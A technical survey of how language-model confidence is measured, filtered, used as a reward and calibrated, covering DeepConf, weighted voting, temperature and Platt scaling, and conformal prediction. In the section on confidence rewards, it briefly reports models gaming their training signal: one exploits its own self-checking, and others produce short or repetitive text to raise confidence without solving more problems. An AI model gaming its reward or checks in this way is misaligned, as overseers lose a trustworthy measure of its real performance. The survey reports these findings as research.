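The correlation was higher after instruction training in 23 of 24 comparisons across the four benchmarks. When the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemma-2-2B on correct GSM8K solutions, the correlation rose from negative to positive during training. Randomly reordering the tokens in each partial trace brought the correlation close to zero or below in all four models tested this way, so it depended on the content of the reasoning as well as its length.

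Correlations were generally lower on MATH, which the researchers attribute to problems beyond the models' ability. This explanation fits the small general-purpose models, but not the two post-trained models with the lowest correlations, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 (−0.77) and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (−0.54), which are both good at mathematics for their size. The experiment limited responses to 600 tokens, far fewer than a reasoning model often needs, and counted unreadable answers as a separate "null" answer. If most completions reached the limit before giving an answer, they could all count as "null", giving low entropy and a low probability for the true answer.

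### Progress within a trace and calibration across questions

Entropy can track the true answer more closely after post-training even if confidence becomes less calibrated. Suppose a base model gives four possible answers a probability of 0.25 each, and each is right a quarter of the time, so its answer distribution is perfectly calibrated. Every trace still has to end on one answer, so as entropy falls, the true answer becomes less probable in three traces out of four. If each trace moves steadily towards its final answer, the average correlation between the fall in entropy and the true answer's probability is about 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

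Suppose a post-trained model ends on the right answer in 80% of traces, always with an answer-token probability of 0.99. In most traces, the true answer becomes more probable as entropy falls, so the average correlation may well be positive. Yet the final confidence is 19 percentage points too high, and a user can't tell from this confidence which traces are wrong. *The Cost of Reasoning* reports that, in a test on visual mathematics problems, the probability of the final answer rose at almost the same rate along right and wrong traces.

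The examples also show that the correlation depends heavily on accuracy. Post-training may have raised the correlation only because more traces ended on the right answer, and fine-tuning Gemma on GSM8K solutions could have done the same. Comparing base and post-trained models on problems they solve equally often would show whether anything besides accuracy changes.

Accuracy might also explain why the Qwen2.5 base models had strongly positive correlations on GSM8K while the Gemma and Llama base models did not. Qwen's pretraining text may also have contained more correct worked solutions. The negative correlations of some base models on GSM8K are harder to explain, because Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned before answering, their most common answer on GSM8K was almost always right. Both studies included Gemma 2 models. Differences in the prompts, the length limit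 or the handling of unreadable answers could be responsible, but neither study tested this.

### The weights or the chat format?

People normally use post-trained models through a chat format, which marks some text as the user's and some as the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether this format causes the overconfidence. They gave multiple-choice questions from MMLU to six pairs of base and instruction-trained models, and ran each instruction-trained model both with and without the chat format. The models answered directly, and the calibration error covers the probabilities of all four options:

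| Model | Base | Trained, plain text | Trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, the change in weights added 0.131 to the error and the chat format added another 0.027. Most of the overconfidence therefore comes from training and remains without the chat format. The format's effect varied by model family, adding about as much error as training did in the two Llama models but almost nothing in Qwen3 4B. The instructions in the two prompts also differed slightly, so some of the effect may come from wording.

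The format had a larger effect when the researchers asked models to judge an answer. They showed each of the four options in turn, as either the assistant's answer or the user's, and asked whether it was correct. The average probability of "true" was 16 percentage points higher when the answer was labeled as the assistant's. When the models rated their confidence on a scale from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points. The options were the same in both cases, so the label alone must have changed the confidence.

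Presenting answers as the user's also reduced the calibration error for the probability of "true" by an average of 0.10. But three of the four options are always wrong, so almost any prompt that lowers an overconfident model's confidence would improve calibration in this test. A stricter test would check whether the change in wording lowers confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones.

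## Does choosing or rewarding confident answers raise accuracy?

Choosing between several answers to the same question is a harder test of a confidence signal than ranking answers across a benchmark, because telling easy questions from hard ones doesn't help. Training a model to be more confident is an even harder test, because the training changes the signal it uses.

### Keeping the most confident traces

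Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, proposed DeepConf, a method that discards a model's least confident reasoning traces before a vote. It starts by giving each token position *i* a confidence score:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j)$$

Here $P_i(j)$ is the probability of the *j*-th most likely token, and *k* is the number of top tokens used. The score is usually high when the distribution is sharp, because the other top tokens then have tiny probabilities, and the negative logarithm of a tiny probability is large. With *k* = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 3.08, while three equal probabilities give 1.10. The score has no upper limit and is not the probability that the answer is right.

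DeepConf then averages these scores over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens. A trace can have high average confidence and still contain a passage where the reasoning broke down, so the method looks at parts of the trace. It can use the least confident window, the average of the least confident 10% of windows, or the last 2,048 tokens. Finally, it keeps the most confident 10% or 90% of the traces and lets them vote, weighting each vote by the trace's confidence $C_t$:

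$$V(a) = \sum_{t\,:\,\text{answer}(t)=a} C_t$$

Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 traces per question, repeatedly drew 512 of them, and compared selecting traces by confidence with plain majority voting. On AIME 2025, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B was right 91.8% of the time with one sample and 97.0% with a plain majority vote. Keeping only the 10% of traces with the most confident endings raised accuracy to 99.9%.

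AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the gain over plain voting amounts to less than one question. Redrawing traces 64 times reduces sampling noise but doesn't add questions. The 99.9% is the best of several scores, since other ways of measuring a trace's confidence gave between 97.4% and 99.4%.

Results varied widely across five models and five benchmarks, with 23 pairings in total. The table gives four of them, chosen to show the range, and the overall average. HMMT is another mathematics competition, and all the confidence scores come from the last 2,048 tokens:

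| Model and benchmark | Plain vote | Weighted vote, all traces | Weighted vote, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 82.7% | 75.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Average of all 23 pairings | 83.0% | 83.2% | 84.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from discarding traces. For example, 60 of 100 traces might end on a wrong answer with an average confidence of 10, while the other 40 end on the right answer with an average of 12. The wrong answer would win the confidence-weighted vote by 600 to 480. But if seven of the ten most confident traces are right, a vote among those ten returns the right answer.

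Filtering raised accuracy in 16 pairings, lowered it in six and left one unchanged. A split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty if the pairings were independent, but they aren't, because the models answered the same questions. When Fu and colleagues chose traces by their confidence in the first 10% of tokens, average accuracy fell to 81.9%, below plain voting. This is better evidence that confidence helped, because it shows that voting with fewer traces doesn't raise accuracy by itself. Confidence near the end of a trace seems to carry some information about which of several answers to a question is right.

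Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to questions on which the most confident traces share a wrong answer. Keeping 90% of the traces was safer but brought little benefit. When they ranked traces by the least confident window, keeping 90% changed accuracy by between −0.21 and +0.73 percentage points across 20 pairings of models and mathematics benchmarks.

### Weighted votes rarely change the answer

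Althoubi tested confidence-weighted voting on the same eight models and five benchmarks as before, with eight samples per question. Six methods each weighted votes by a single signal, such as response length or the answer's log probability, and a seventh combined all six. That made 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

Weighted voting was not significantly better than plain voting in any test after correction for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five tests had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. But the tests were unlikely to detect a small benefit, because the two votes agreed in 98.5% of cases. When they disagreed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in all the remaining disagreements, weighting raised overall accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

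This result agrees with DeepConf about weighting. In Fu and colleagues' data too, weighting raised average accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The two studies disagree only if filtering counts as a kind of weighting, and Althoubi explicitly leaves filtering out of the test. Filtering would also make little sense with eight samples, since keeping the top 10% would leave a single response.

Other differences make it hard to predict what filtering would have done for Althoubi's models. All of Fu and colleagues' models were trained to reason at length, while half of Althoubi's eight had reasoning switched off or no such training. None of Althoubi's six signals measured confidence over the end of the trace. MATH-500 also left less room for improvement, because plain voting was already right on 88% to 97% of questions. But Qwen3-8B lost seven points on AIME 2025, so room for improvement doesn't guarantee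 a gain. A direct comparison would apply both methods to the same few hundred traces per question.

### When voting lowers accuracy on most questions

Plain voting, the baseline, can also lower the chance of a right answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared a single sample with a vote among 64 on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. Voting made a right answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, but it raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

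Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering it on most questions. For example, a model might favour a wrong answer on six of ten questions, giving the right one 20% of the time, and be right 55% of the time on the other four. A single sample is then right 34% of the time on average. A vote over many samples gets the first six wrong and the other four right, which raises accuracy to 40%.

The share of harmed questions is high mostly because the benchmark is hard for these models. A large vote returns the answer the model gives most often, which was wrong on more than 60% of the questions. Bahuguna also counts any drop in accuracy as harm, however small.

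Using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question could raise accuracy to as much as 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, though Bahuguna estimates these figures are 4 to 5 points too high. The study tried to get some of this gain without the key by drawing eight samples first. If at least 75% of them agreed, the system returned their answer. Otherwise, it took the vote of 64 samples. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost the same as always using 64 samples, but the rule needed only 63% to 71% as many samples.

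Bahuguna found that the rule did not raise accuracy and calls this unexplained. Althoubi suggests that reasoning makes wrong answers coincide, but that may not apply here, because Bahuguna's two models wrote out their working but are not reasoning models. A simpler explanation is that the rule always returns the winner of a vote. When six of eight samples agree, a vote among 64 samples will usually have the same winner, so the rule saves samples without changing many answers.

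Token probabilities did no better. Bahuguna stopped sampling after four responses if their average token entropy was low, which left Qwen's accuracy at 31.8% on the 151 questions in this test. The average response had 602 tokens, so the few tokens that decide the answer barely affected the mean. The short responses also limit any comparison with DeepConf, because most of them would fit entirely within its 2,048-token window.

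A later version of the paper looks at the answer letter itself. When one of Qwen's responses disagreed with the majority, the model still typically gave its chosen letter at least 700 million times the probability of any other. Across all questions, the share of responses with a large lead for the chosen letter was 5.9 percentage points higher among right responses than among wrong ones. Among responses to the same question, the difference was −1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to +2.2. The size of the lead could therefore help identify easier questions, but not choose between answers to the same question. These results cover one model, and the workshop reviewers who accepted the original paper did not see them.

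### Stopping early

Confidence can also save computation. One version of DeepConf checks the confidence of traces while the model is still writing them. It first generates 16 complete traces and sets a threshold from the most confident 10%, so one or two traces determine it. It then stops generating any trace whose window confidence falls below the threshold. Sampling ends once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote, or at the limit of 512 traces.

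In tests with three models on four mathematics benchmarks, this version of the method used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a plain vote over 512 answers. Accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +7.8 percentage points. The 99.9% accuracy and the 84.7% token reduction appear together in the paper's abstract, but they come from different versions of the method. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B used 84.7% fewer tokens and reached 97.9% accuracy, compared with 97.1% for the plain vote in the same test.

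Much of the token saving comes from stopping once the answers agree. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, abandoning weak traces saved about 30% of the tokens, and also stopping at 95% agreement raised the saving to 67%. A plain vote could also stop when nearly all the answers agree, so comparing against a plain vote with a fixed 512 samples overstates how much token confidence contributes.

Another approach ends a single reasoning trace early, when low token entropy suggests that the model has found its answer. In reasoning models, this seems able to reduce computation by 25% to 50% without lowering accuracy, but the right threshold differs between models. The signal also appears to be missing in Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary instruction-trained model.

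Both kinds of early stopping are most likely to go wrong on confident errors. If every trace gives the same wrong answer, sampling ends as early as it would on an easy question. Within a trace, a model might settle on 12, become very confident, and then find its mistake while checking the result. A system that stops when entropy drops would return 12. This can happen even if average accuracy stays the same, because stopping early can also prevent a model from abandoning a right answer, and the two effects may cancel out.

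Abandoning hesitant traces has a similar drawback, because it may remove some traces just as they are about to improve. Fu and colleagues observe that confidence drops around words such as "wait" and "however", and describe such passages as disruptions that lead to errors. But these words also appear when a model starts correcting an error.

### Confidence as a reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, someone has to supply the right answers. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, replaced them with the model's own confidence. The reward for a response of *T* tokens is its average token entropy with the sign reversed:

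$$R = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

The model writes five responses to each question, and training makes the ones with lower entropy more likely. Models often lose points on benchmarks because they write a right answer in the wrong format, so the researchers also trained each model with a reward for correct formatting alone. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Benchmark | Before training | Format reward | Confidence reward |
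|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.6% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| MATH-500 | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| AMC | 42.3% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 11.0% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
| GPQA | 31.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% |

The confidence reward beat the format reward in 25 of 30 comparisons across six models, so it does more than teach formatting. For one model, the confidence reward raised the average score from 50.2% to 57.7%, while the format reward and a random reward of 0 or 1 each raised it to 52.8%.

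On every benchmark except GSM8K, however, the model trained on the test questions. Because it never saw the answers, this is a fair test of adapting a model to a fixed set of questions, but it shows little about new ones. GSM8K has separate training questions, and there the confidence reward beat the format reward in only three of six models. The difference was nearly ten points for Mistral-7B and between −0.7 and +1.0 points for the other five.

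The researchers also found that confidence in the last part of a response predicted accuracy much better than confidence in the first part, which matches Fu and colleagues' results. Confidence in the answer tokens alone predicted accuracy poorly. The researchers warn that the method could "fail catastrophically" if a model is overconfident.

### Two questions, one right favourite

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why rewards like this can both help and harm. Their main case gives a response a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer among the model's own samples, and 0 otherwise. If the majority answer has a probability of *p*, the best response to this reward changes it to

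$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the current model. In other words, each round multiplies the odds of the favourite answer by the same factor, whether that answer is right or wrong. Real training moves only part of the way in each step.

Take two questions with two possible answers each. On question A, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6. On question B, it gives the right answer only 0.3 and favours the wrong one. If each round multiplies the favourite's odds by three, the probabilities change as follows:

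| Round | Right answer to A | Right answer to B | Average accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The model becomes reliable on A and almost always wrong on B. Average accuracy rises slightly, but the reward makes it look as if the model has nearly mastered both questions. The error on B also becomes harder to detect. Before training, ten sampled answers to B had a 97% chance of including at least one right answer, but after three rounds the chance falls to 15%. A reward based on the answer key would instead make the right answer to B more likely.

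### Why accuracy eventually falls

He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes, training moves all the probability to it. Single-sample accuracy on the training questions then approaches the initial accuracy of majority voting. This would explain an early gain, because a vote is usually more accurate than one sample. By the same proof, accuracy should then level off, but in their experiments it fell.

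In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on AIME and AMC. At first, rewarding answers that matched the model's majority answer worked as well as rewarding correct answers, or better. Later, the majority reward kept rising while accuracy declined. Changing the training settings mostly delayed this collapse, which occurred after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings.

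The theorem treats each question separately, but the same network answers all of them, so a change that makes the model more confident about one question can alter its answers to others. Results from training sets of different sizes support this explanation. With 32 or 128 problems, the model remained stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more it collapsed. Prabhudesai and colleagues mostly trained on sets of 30 to 500 questions, which may be one reason they saw improvements without a collapse.

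Training on a single problem comes closer to the theorem's assumptions. This is what He and colleagues did with each of 25 problems, using a reward based on the probability of the tokens in each response. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. In two others it switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and in one it switched from right to wrong. The switches to a right answer happened where the model's preferred answer was wrong but its most confident sample was usually right.

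Training on wrong answers sometimes helped with other questions. The researchers selected 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The model became more certain of these wrong answers, but its accuracy on AIME and AMC improved. It can't have learned the right solutions from this reward, so the gain must come from something more general. He and colleagues suggest that the model also became more certain on test questions where its most likely answer was right. They also cite work by Zhang and colleagues that attributes early gains to better formatting, and later losses to the loss of high-entropy linking words that support reasoning. Better formatting probably helps a base model like this one more than an instruction-trained one.

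Training failed in different ways depending on the reward. Rewarding the probability of a whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy, as Prabhudesai and colleagues did, led to repetitive text, because a phrase the model has already repeated several times is easy to predict. In both cases the model became more confident without solving more problems.

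He and colleagues also tried a reward that depends less on the model's initial preference. They used Countdown, a puzzle where finding an expression that reaches the target is hard but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. The reward was the model's own judgment of whether its expressions were correct. These judgments became less accurate after about 200 steps, as the model began to exploit its own checking, but then recovered. Accuracy on new puzzles rose well above what a confidence reward achieved. The base model reached this accuracy with only one of two checking prompts, while an instruction-trained version improved with both.

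## How can spread be turned into a probability of being right?

A developer can convert a model's confidence into a probability of being right by testing the model on questions with known answers. The developer records the model's confidence on each question and fits a function that maps confidence to the observed share of right answers, without changing the model. This step is needed because an agreement of 0.9 doesn't by itself mean that an answer has a 90% chance of being right.

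### Three ways to correct confidence

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. Guo and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for image and document classifiers, which had become more accurate than older networks but overconfident. They suggest this happened partly because, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its log loss further only by becoming more confident.

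The method adjusts the softmax temperature, *T*, which is the same as raising each probability to the power of 1/*T* and rescaling:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

The developer picks the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled examples. Suppose *T* is 2.5 and the model gives three options probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Raising them to the power of 1/2.5, or 0.4, gives 0.959, 0.345 and 0.246. Dividing each by their total, 1.550, gives 0.62, 0.22 and 0.16. The first option is still the most likely, so the model's choice is unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish this use of temperature from the more common one, in which a user sets it by hand to vary the generated text. The correction applies only to the recorded probabilities, after the model has produced them.

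In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a model trained with reinforcement learning. Its probabilities for answer options were far too extreme, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three test sets. The researchers called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier training might distort the probabilities in ways no temperature could fix. This may be true of current reasoning models. In Yaldiz and colleagues' tests, almost every answer token had a probability above 0.99 after a reasoning trace. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 would lower 0.99 to 0.86, but nearly all answers would still have about the same confidence.

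Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to any score *z*:

$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

The result, *c*, is the estimated chance that the answer is right, and the labelled examples determine *a* and *b*. This converts entropy, which is measured in bits, into a probability. If the fit gives *a* = −1.5 and *b* = 2, an entropy of 0 bits becomes a probability of 0.88, 1 bit becomes 0.62, and 2 bits become 0.27.

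*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that when the only outcomes are right and wrong, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with *b* = 0. Temperature scaling therefore can't lower a confidence from above 0.5 to below 0.5. If a model outputs 90% confidence but is right less than half the time, even an infinite temperature only lowers that confidence to 0.5. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a one-billion-parameter model for which the fitted temperature rose to the highest value the search allowed.

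Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It only requires that the estimated chance of being right never falls as confidence rises. Suppose a developer has marked 40 answers:

| Original confidence | Right answers | Share right | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

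The answers at 0.8 were right less often than those at 0.7. The method merges the two groups, which together were right on 12 of 20 answers, and gives all their answers a confidence of 0.6. Because the method is so flexible, a few lucky or unlucky answers can change the result.

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested these corrections on mathematics questions with five open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Platt scaling and isotonic regression generally reduced the calibration error on new questions from the same dataset. Isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 labelled examples, though the number needed depended on how hard the dataset was. Before any correction, the average token probability over the whole response was better calibrated than the probability of the answer tokens alone.

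### What a correction can't do

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.95, and 20 are wrong. A correction lowers the confidence of all 100 to 0.80, which matches the share that are right. The calibration error falls from 0.15 to zero and the Brier score from 0.183 to 0.160. But the 20 wrong answers still have the same confidence as the 80 right ones, so someone who wants to check only the doubtful answers still has to check all 100.

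Any correction that uses only one score, and never gives a higher score a lower confidence, has this limit because it can't rank one answer above another that had the same or a higher score. A developer needs a second signal to find the errors. Suppose another model disagrees with 25 of the 100 answers, and 15 of those are wrong. The developer could then give those 25 answers a confidence of 0.40 and the other 75 a confidence of 0.93. The average confidence is still 0.80, but the Brier score falls to 0.107, and checking those 25 low-confidence answers finds 15 of the 20 errors.

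Temperature scaling is a partial exception because it uses the whole distribution. It keeps the options within a question in the same order but can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose one question has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 for two options and almost nothing for the other two, while a second has 0.61 for one option and 0.13 for each of the other three. At a temperature of 2.5, the top probabilities become 0.54 and 0.38, so the first question now has the higher confidence. This reordering is a side effect of the formula and may not improve the ranking.

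*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives an extreme example from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The best temperature for correcting a model's stated confidence was about 47.9, which squeezed values between 50% and 100% into a range from 50% to 62% and turned a stated confidence of 95% into about 51.5%. The order of the answers stayed the same, so a system that answered only the questions it was most confident about would have made exactly as many mistakes as before.

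The small models in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* show the same limit. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, three models had a median stated confidence of 0.90 to 0.95 but were right only 27% to 78% of the time. Corrections reduced the calibration error to 0.09 or less, so the corrected confidences were fairly accurate on average. But their AUROC was just 0.54 to 0.58, which made them almost useless for choosing which answers to trust.

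### Which measure of agreement works best?

Agreement between sampled answers can serve as a confidence without any labelled examples. Lyu and colleagues tested how well this works with eleven models on nine datasets, which covered mathematics word problems, questions that combine several facts, planning, and reasoning about family relationships. They compared agreement, the margin between the two most common answers, and an entropy score that is 1 when all answers match. The alternatives were token probabilities, stated confidence, and the probability a model gives to "true" when asked about its own answer. The table shows Brier scores for seven of the models, with lower scores being better:

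| Model | Agreement | Margin | Entropy | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.154 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.252 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.205 | 0.324 |
| Olmo-7B, base | 0.202 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.514 |
| Olmo-7B, after reinforcement learning from human feedback | 0.268 | 0.259 | 0.253 | 0.523 |

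Agreement, entropy and margin all beat the alternatives for every model in the table, though the only alternative tested on the open-weight models was token probability. Agreement was best for Codex and most open-weight models, while margin and entropy were slightly better for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Entropy did best on family relationships for every model, and agreement did best on planning for all but one.

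Lyu and colleagues suspect that the difference between models comes from reinforcement learning with human feedback, which GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had been through. Their only direct evidence is the pair of Olmo models. The scale of the measures could be a simple explanation for the difference. If 30 of 40 samples give one answer and 10 give another, agreement is 0.75, the margin is 0.50 and the entropy score is 0.19. The margin can never be higher than agreement, and the entropy score is usually lower too. Since post-training tends to make models overconfident, a measure that gives lower numbers will be closer to their accuracy. A fitted correction would remove this advantage because it adjusts the scale of each measure. The choice of measure would then matter only if the measures ranked the answers differently.

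In a test with GPT-3.5-turbo, taking more samples per question improved calibration on three of the four datasets, up to about 15 or 20 samples. Three to five samples gave a much better estimate than one. The models are old, but the finding that agreement between samples is a better starting point than token probabilities matches Althoubi's results with newer models.

### Estimating accuracy for a whole subject

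Sometimes a company only needs to know how often its model is right on a type of question, such as chemistry, rather than whether a particular answer is right. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) estimate this rate from token entropy. They tested nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten mathematics and science benchmarks.

For each response, they calculate the entropy at every token from the 20 most likely tokens, because commercial services often reveal no more than that. Ten statistics then summarize the response, including the highest entropy, the average and several percentiles. A small classifier learns from marked responses to convert these statistics into a probability of being right. The average of these probabilities over a benchmark is the estimated accuracy:

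$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j$$

If half the responses have a 0.9 probability of being correct and half have 0.5, the estimated accuracy is the average, 70%. This average can be accurate even when the individual probabilities are not, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

The researchers trained the classifier on two benchmarks and tested it on the other eight. When the training benchmarks were one very easy and one very hard, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. With two benchmarks of medium difficulty, they were off by 6 to 17 points. The estimates ranked the benchmarks more reliably than they predicted the accuracy on each one. In the easy-and-hard setup, the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy was at least 0.90 for eight of the nine models and 0.76 for Qwen3-8B.

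The choice of marked examples mattered more than the choice of classifier. Training on a single benchmark gave a median error of 20 to 27 points, while training on four reduced it to 6 to 16 points. If the training questions are all easy or all hard, they produce too few wrong or right answers, respectively, for a classifier to learn to tell the two apart.

A much simpler method did nearly as well. The researchers added up the entropy of all the tokens in a response and converted the total to a probability with Platt scaling. The median error across models was 10 points, compared with 8 for the full method. Using average entropy instead gave an error of 17 points. Some of the total's advantage probably comes from response length, which is fine here because the aim is to measure how hard a subject is for the model. Errors of around 10 points are still too large for a precise estimate, and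 Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recommend using the method mainly to decide which subjects to check first.

### Does a correction work on new tasks?

Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled examples and the later questions come from the same distribution. When they don't, the correction can give misleading probabilities, because a model can be much less accurate on puzzles than on arithmetic at the same confidence, as in the earlier example.

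*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured how much overconfidence, defined as average confidence minus accuracy, depends on the task. It tested five decision models, which return a label with a probability instead of writing text. The models judged whether responses contained a certain kind of error, such as a false fact or a violated instruction, on 9,852 items from six datasets. The dataset accounted for 58% of the variance in overconfidence and the model for only 15%, with the rest due to particular combinations of the two and to noise. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was overconfident by 18 percentage points on average, but by 31 points when it judged whether a response contradicted its source.

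The result comes from classifiers judging other models' text, so the percentages may not apply to a language model that solves problems itself. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, which compares stated confidence, seems to find the opposite. It fitted temperatures for 14 model-task pairs. The calibration error was 0.157 with one temperature for all pairs, 0.155 with one per task, and 0.072 with one per pair. The paper concludes that knowing the task hardly helps and knowing the model halves the error. But it doesn't report the error with one temperature per model, so the improvement could depend on knowing both. Both studies support fitting a separate correction for each model on each task.

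Ma and colleagues often found that a correction fitted on one dataset worked on a second, but a correction fitted on the second did not work on the first. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that temperature scaling removed only part of a post-trained Mistral-7B's overconfidence on unfamiliar data.

A cut-off for trusting answers can fail as badly as a correction when it is reused on different questions. In the study of small models, the researchers chose cut-offs on school science questions to keep the error rate below 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA. Every model exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Fitting a new correction on TruthfulQA reduced the excess for Gemma3-12B from 12.6 to 0.9 points. The excess for Llama3.1-8B stayed near 30 points because its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

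### Returning a set of answers

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to build a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. When the model is uncertain, the method returns a larger set instead of a lower confidence.

The developer first records the probability that the model gives to the right answer on each of *n* labelled questions, and subtracts it from 1. A high score means that the model considered the right answer unlikely. To allow an error rate of $\alpha$, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes number

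$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the limit, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 questions and an error rate of 10%, this is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.88. For each new question, the set then includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.12. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 give a set with one answer, while 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05 give a set with three.

If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 labelled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. So it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. This guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, though a poor model produces large sets.

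But the 90% is an average over all questions, because the argument treats the new question as a random draw from the whole mix. If half the questions are routine arithmetic and half are puzzles, the sets could contain the right answer to every arithmetic question but only 80% of the puzzles. The error rate can also be above 10% on questions where the model puts most of its probability on one answer. Suppose 60 of 100 questions get a single answer and 8 of these are wrong, while 2 of the 40 larger sets miss the right answer. Coverage is 90% overall, but a user who trusts the single answers will be wrong about 13% of the time. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.98, the set in this example will contain only that answer.

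The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of labelled questions that the developer could have collected. The true coverage of any one limit based on 99 questions will usually be between about 84% and 96%. With 999 questions, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%. A developer can set separate limits for arithmetic and puzzles, but each type then needs its own labelled questions.

Conformal prediction is easiest to use with a fixed list of options. For open-ended questions, the user must first generate candidate answers, for example by sampling, and the prediction set can't contain a correct answer that wasn't generated.

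### A procedure for practical use

A developer who wants a usable probability could proceed as follows, with about 300 labelled questions for each type of task:

1. Draw the questions at random from real use, and have someone mark the model's answers. A public benchmark may have a very different mix of easy and hard questions.
2. Sample about ten answers per question with the same prompt and temperature as in real use. Return the most common answer and record the agreement. If ten samples cost too much, three to five are a reasonable start.
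3. Calculate the AUROC before fitting anything. If it is close to 0.5, no correction will make the confidence useful for choosing between answers, and a different signal is necessary, such as a second model.
4. Fit the correction on 100 of the questions. Platt scaling has only two numbers to estimate, so it is the safer choice with so few. Isotonic regression can work with 50, but it becomes more dependable with several hundred.
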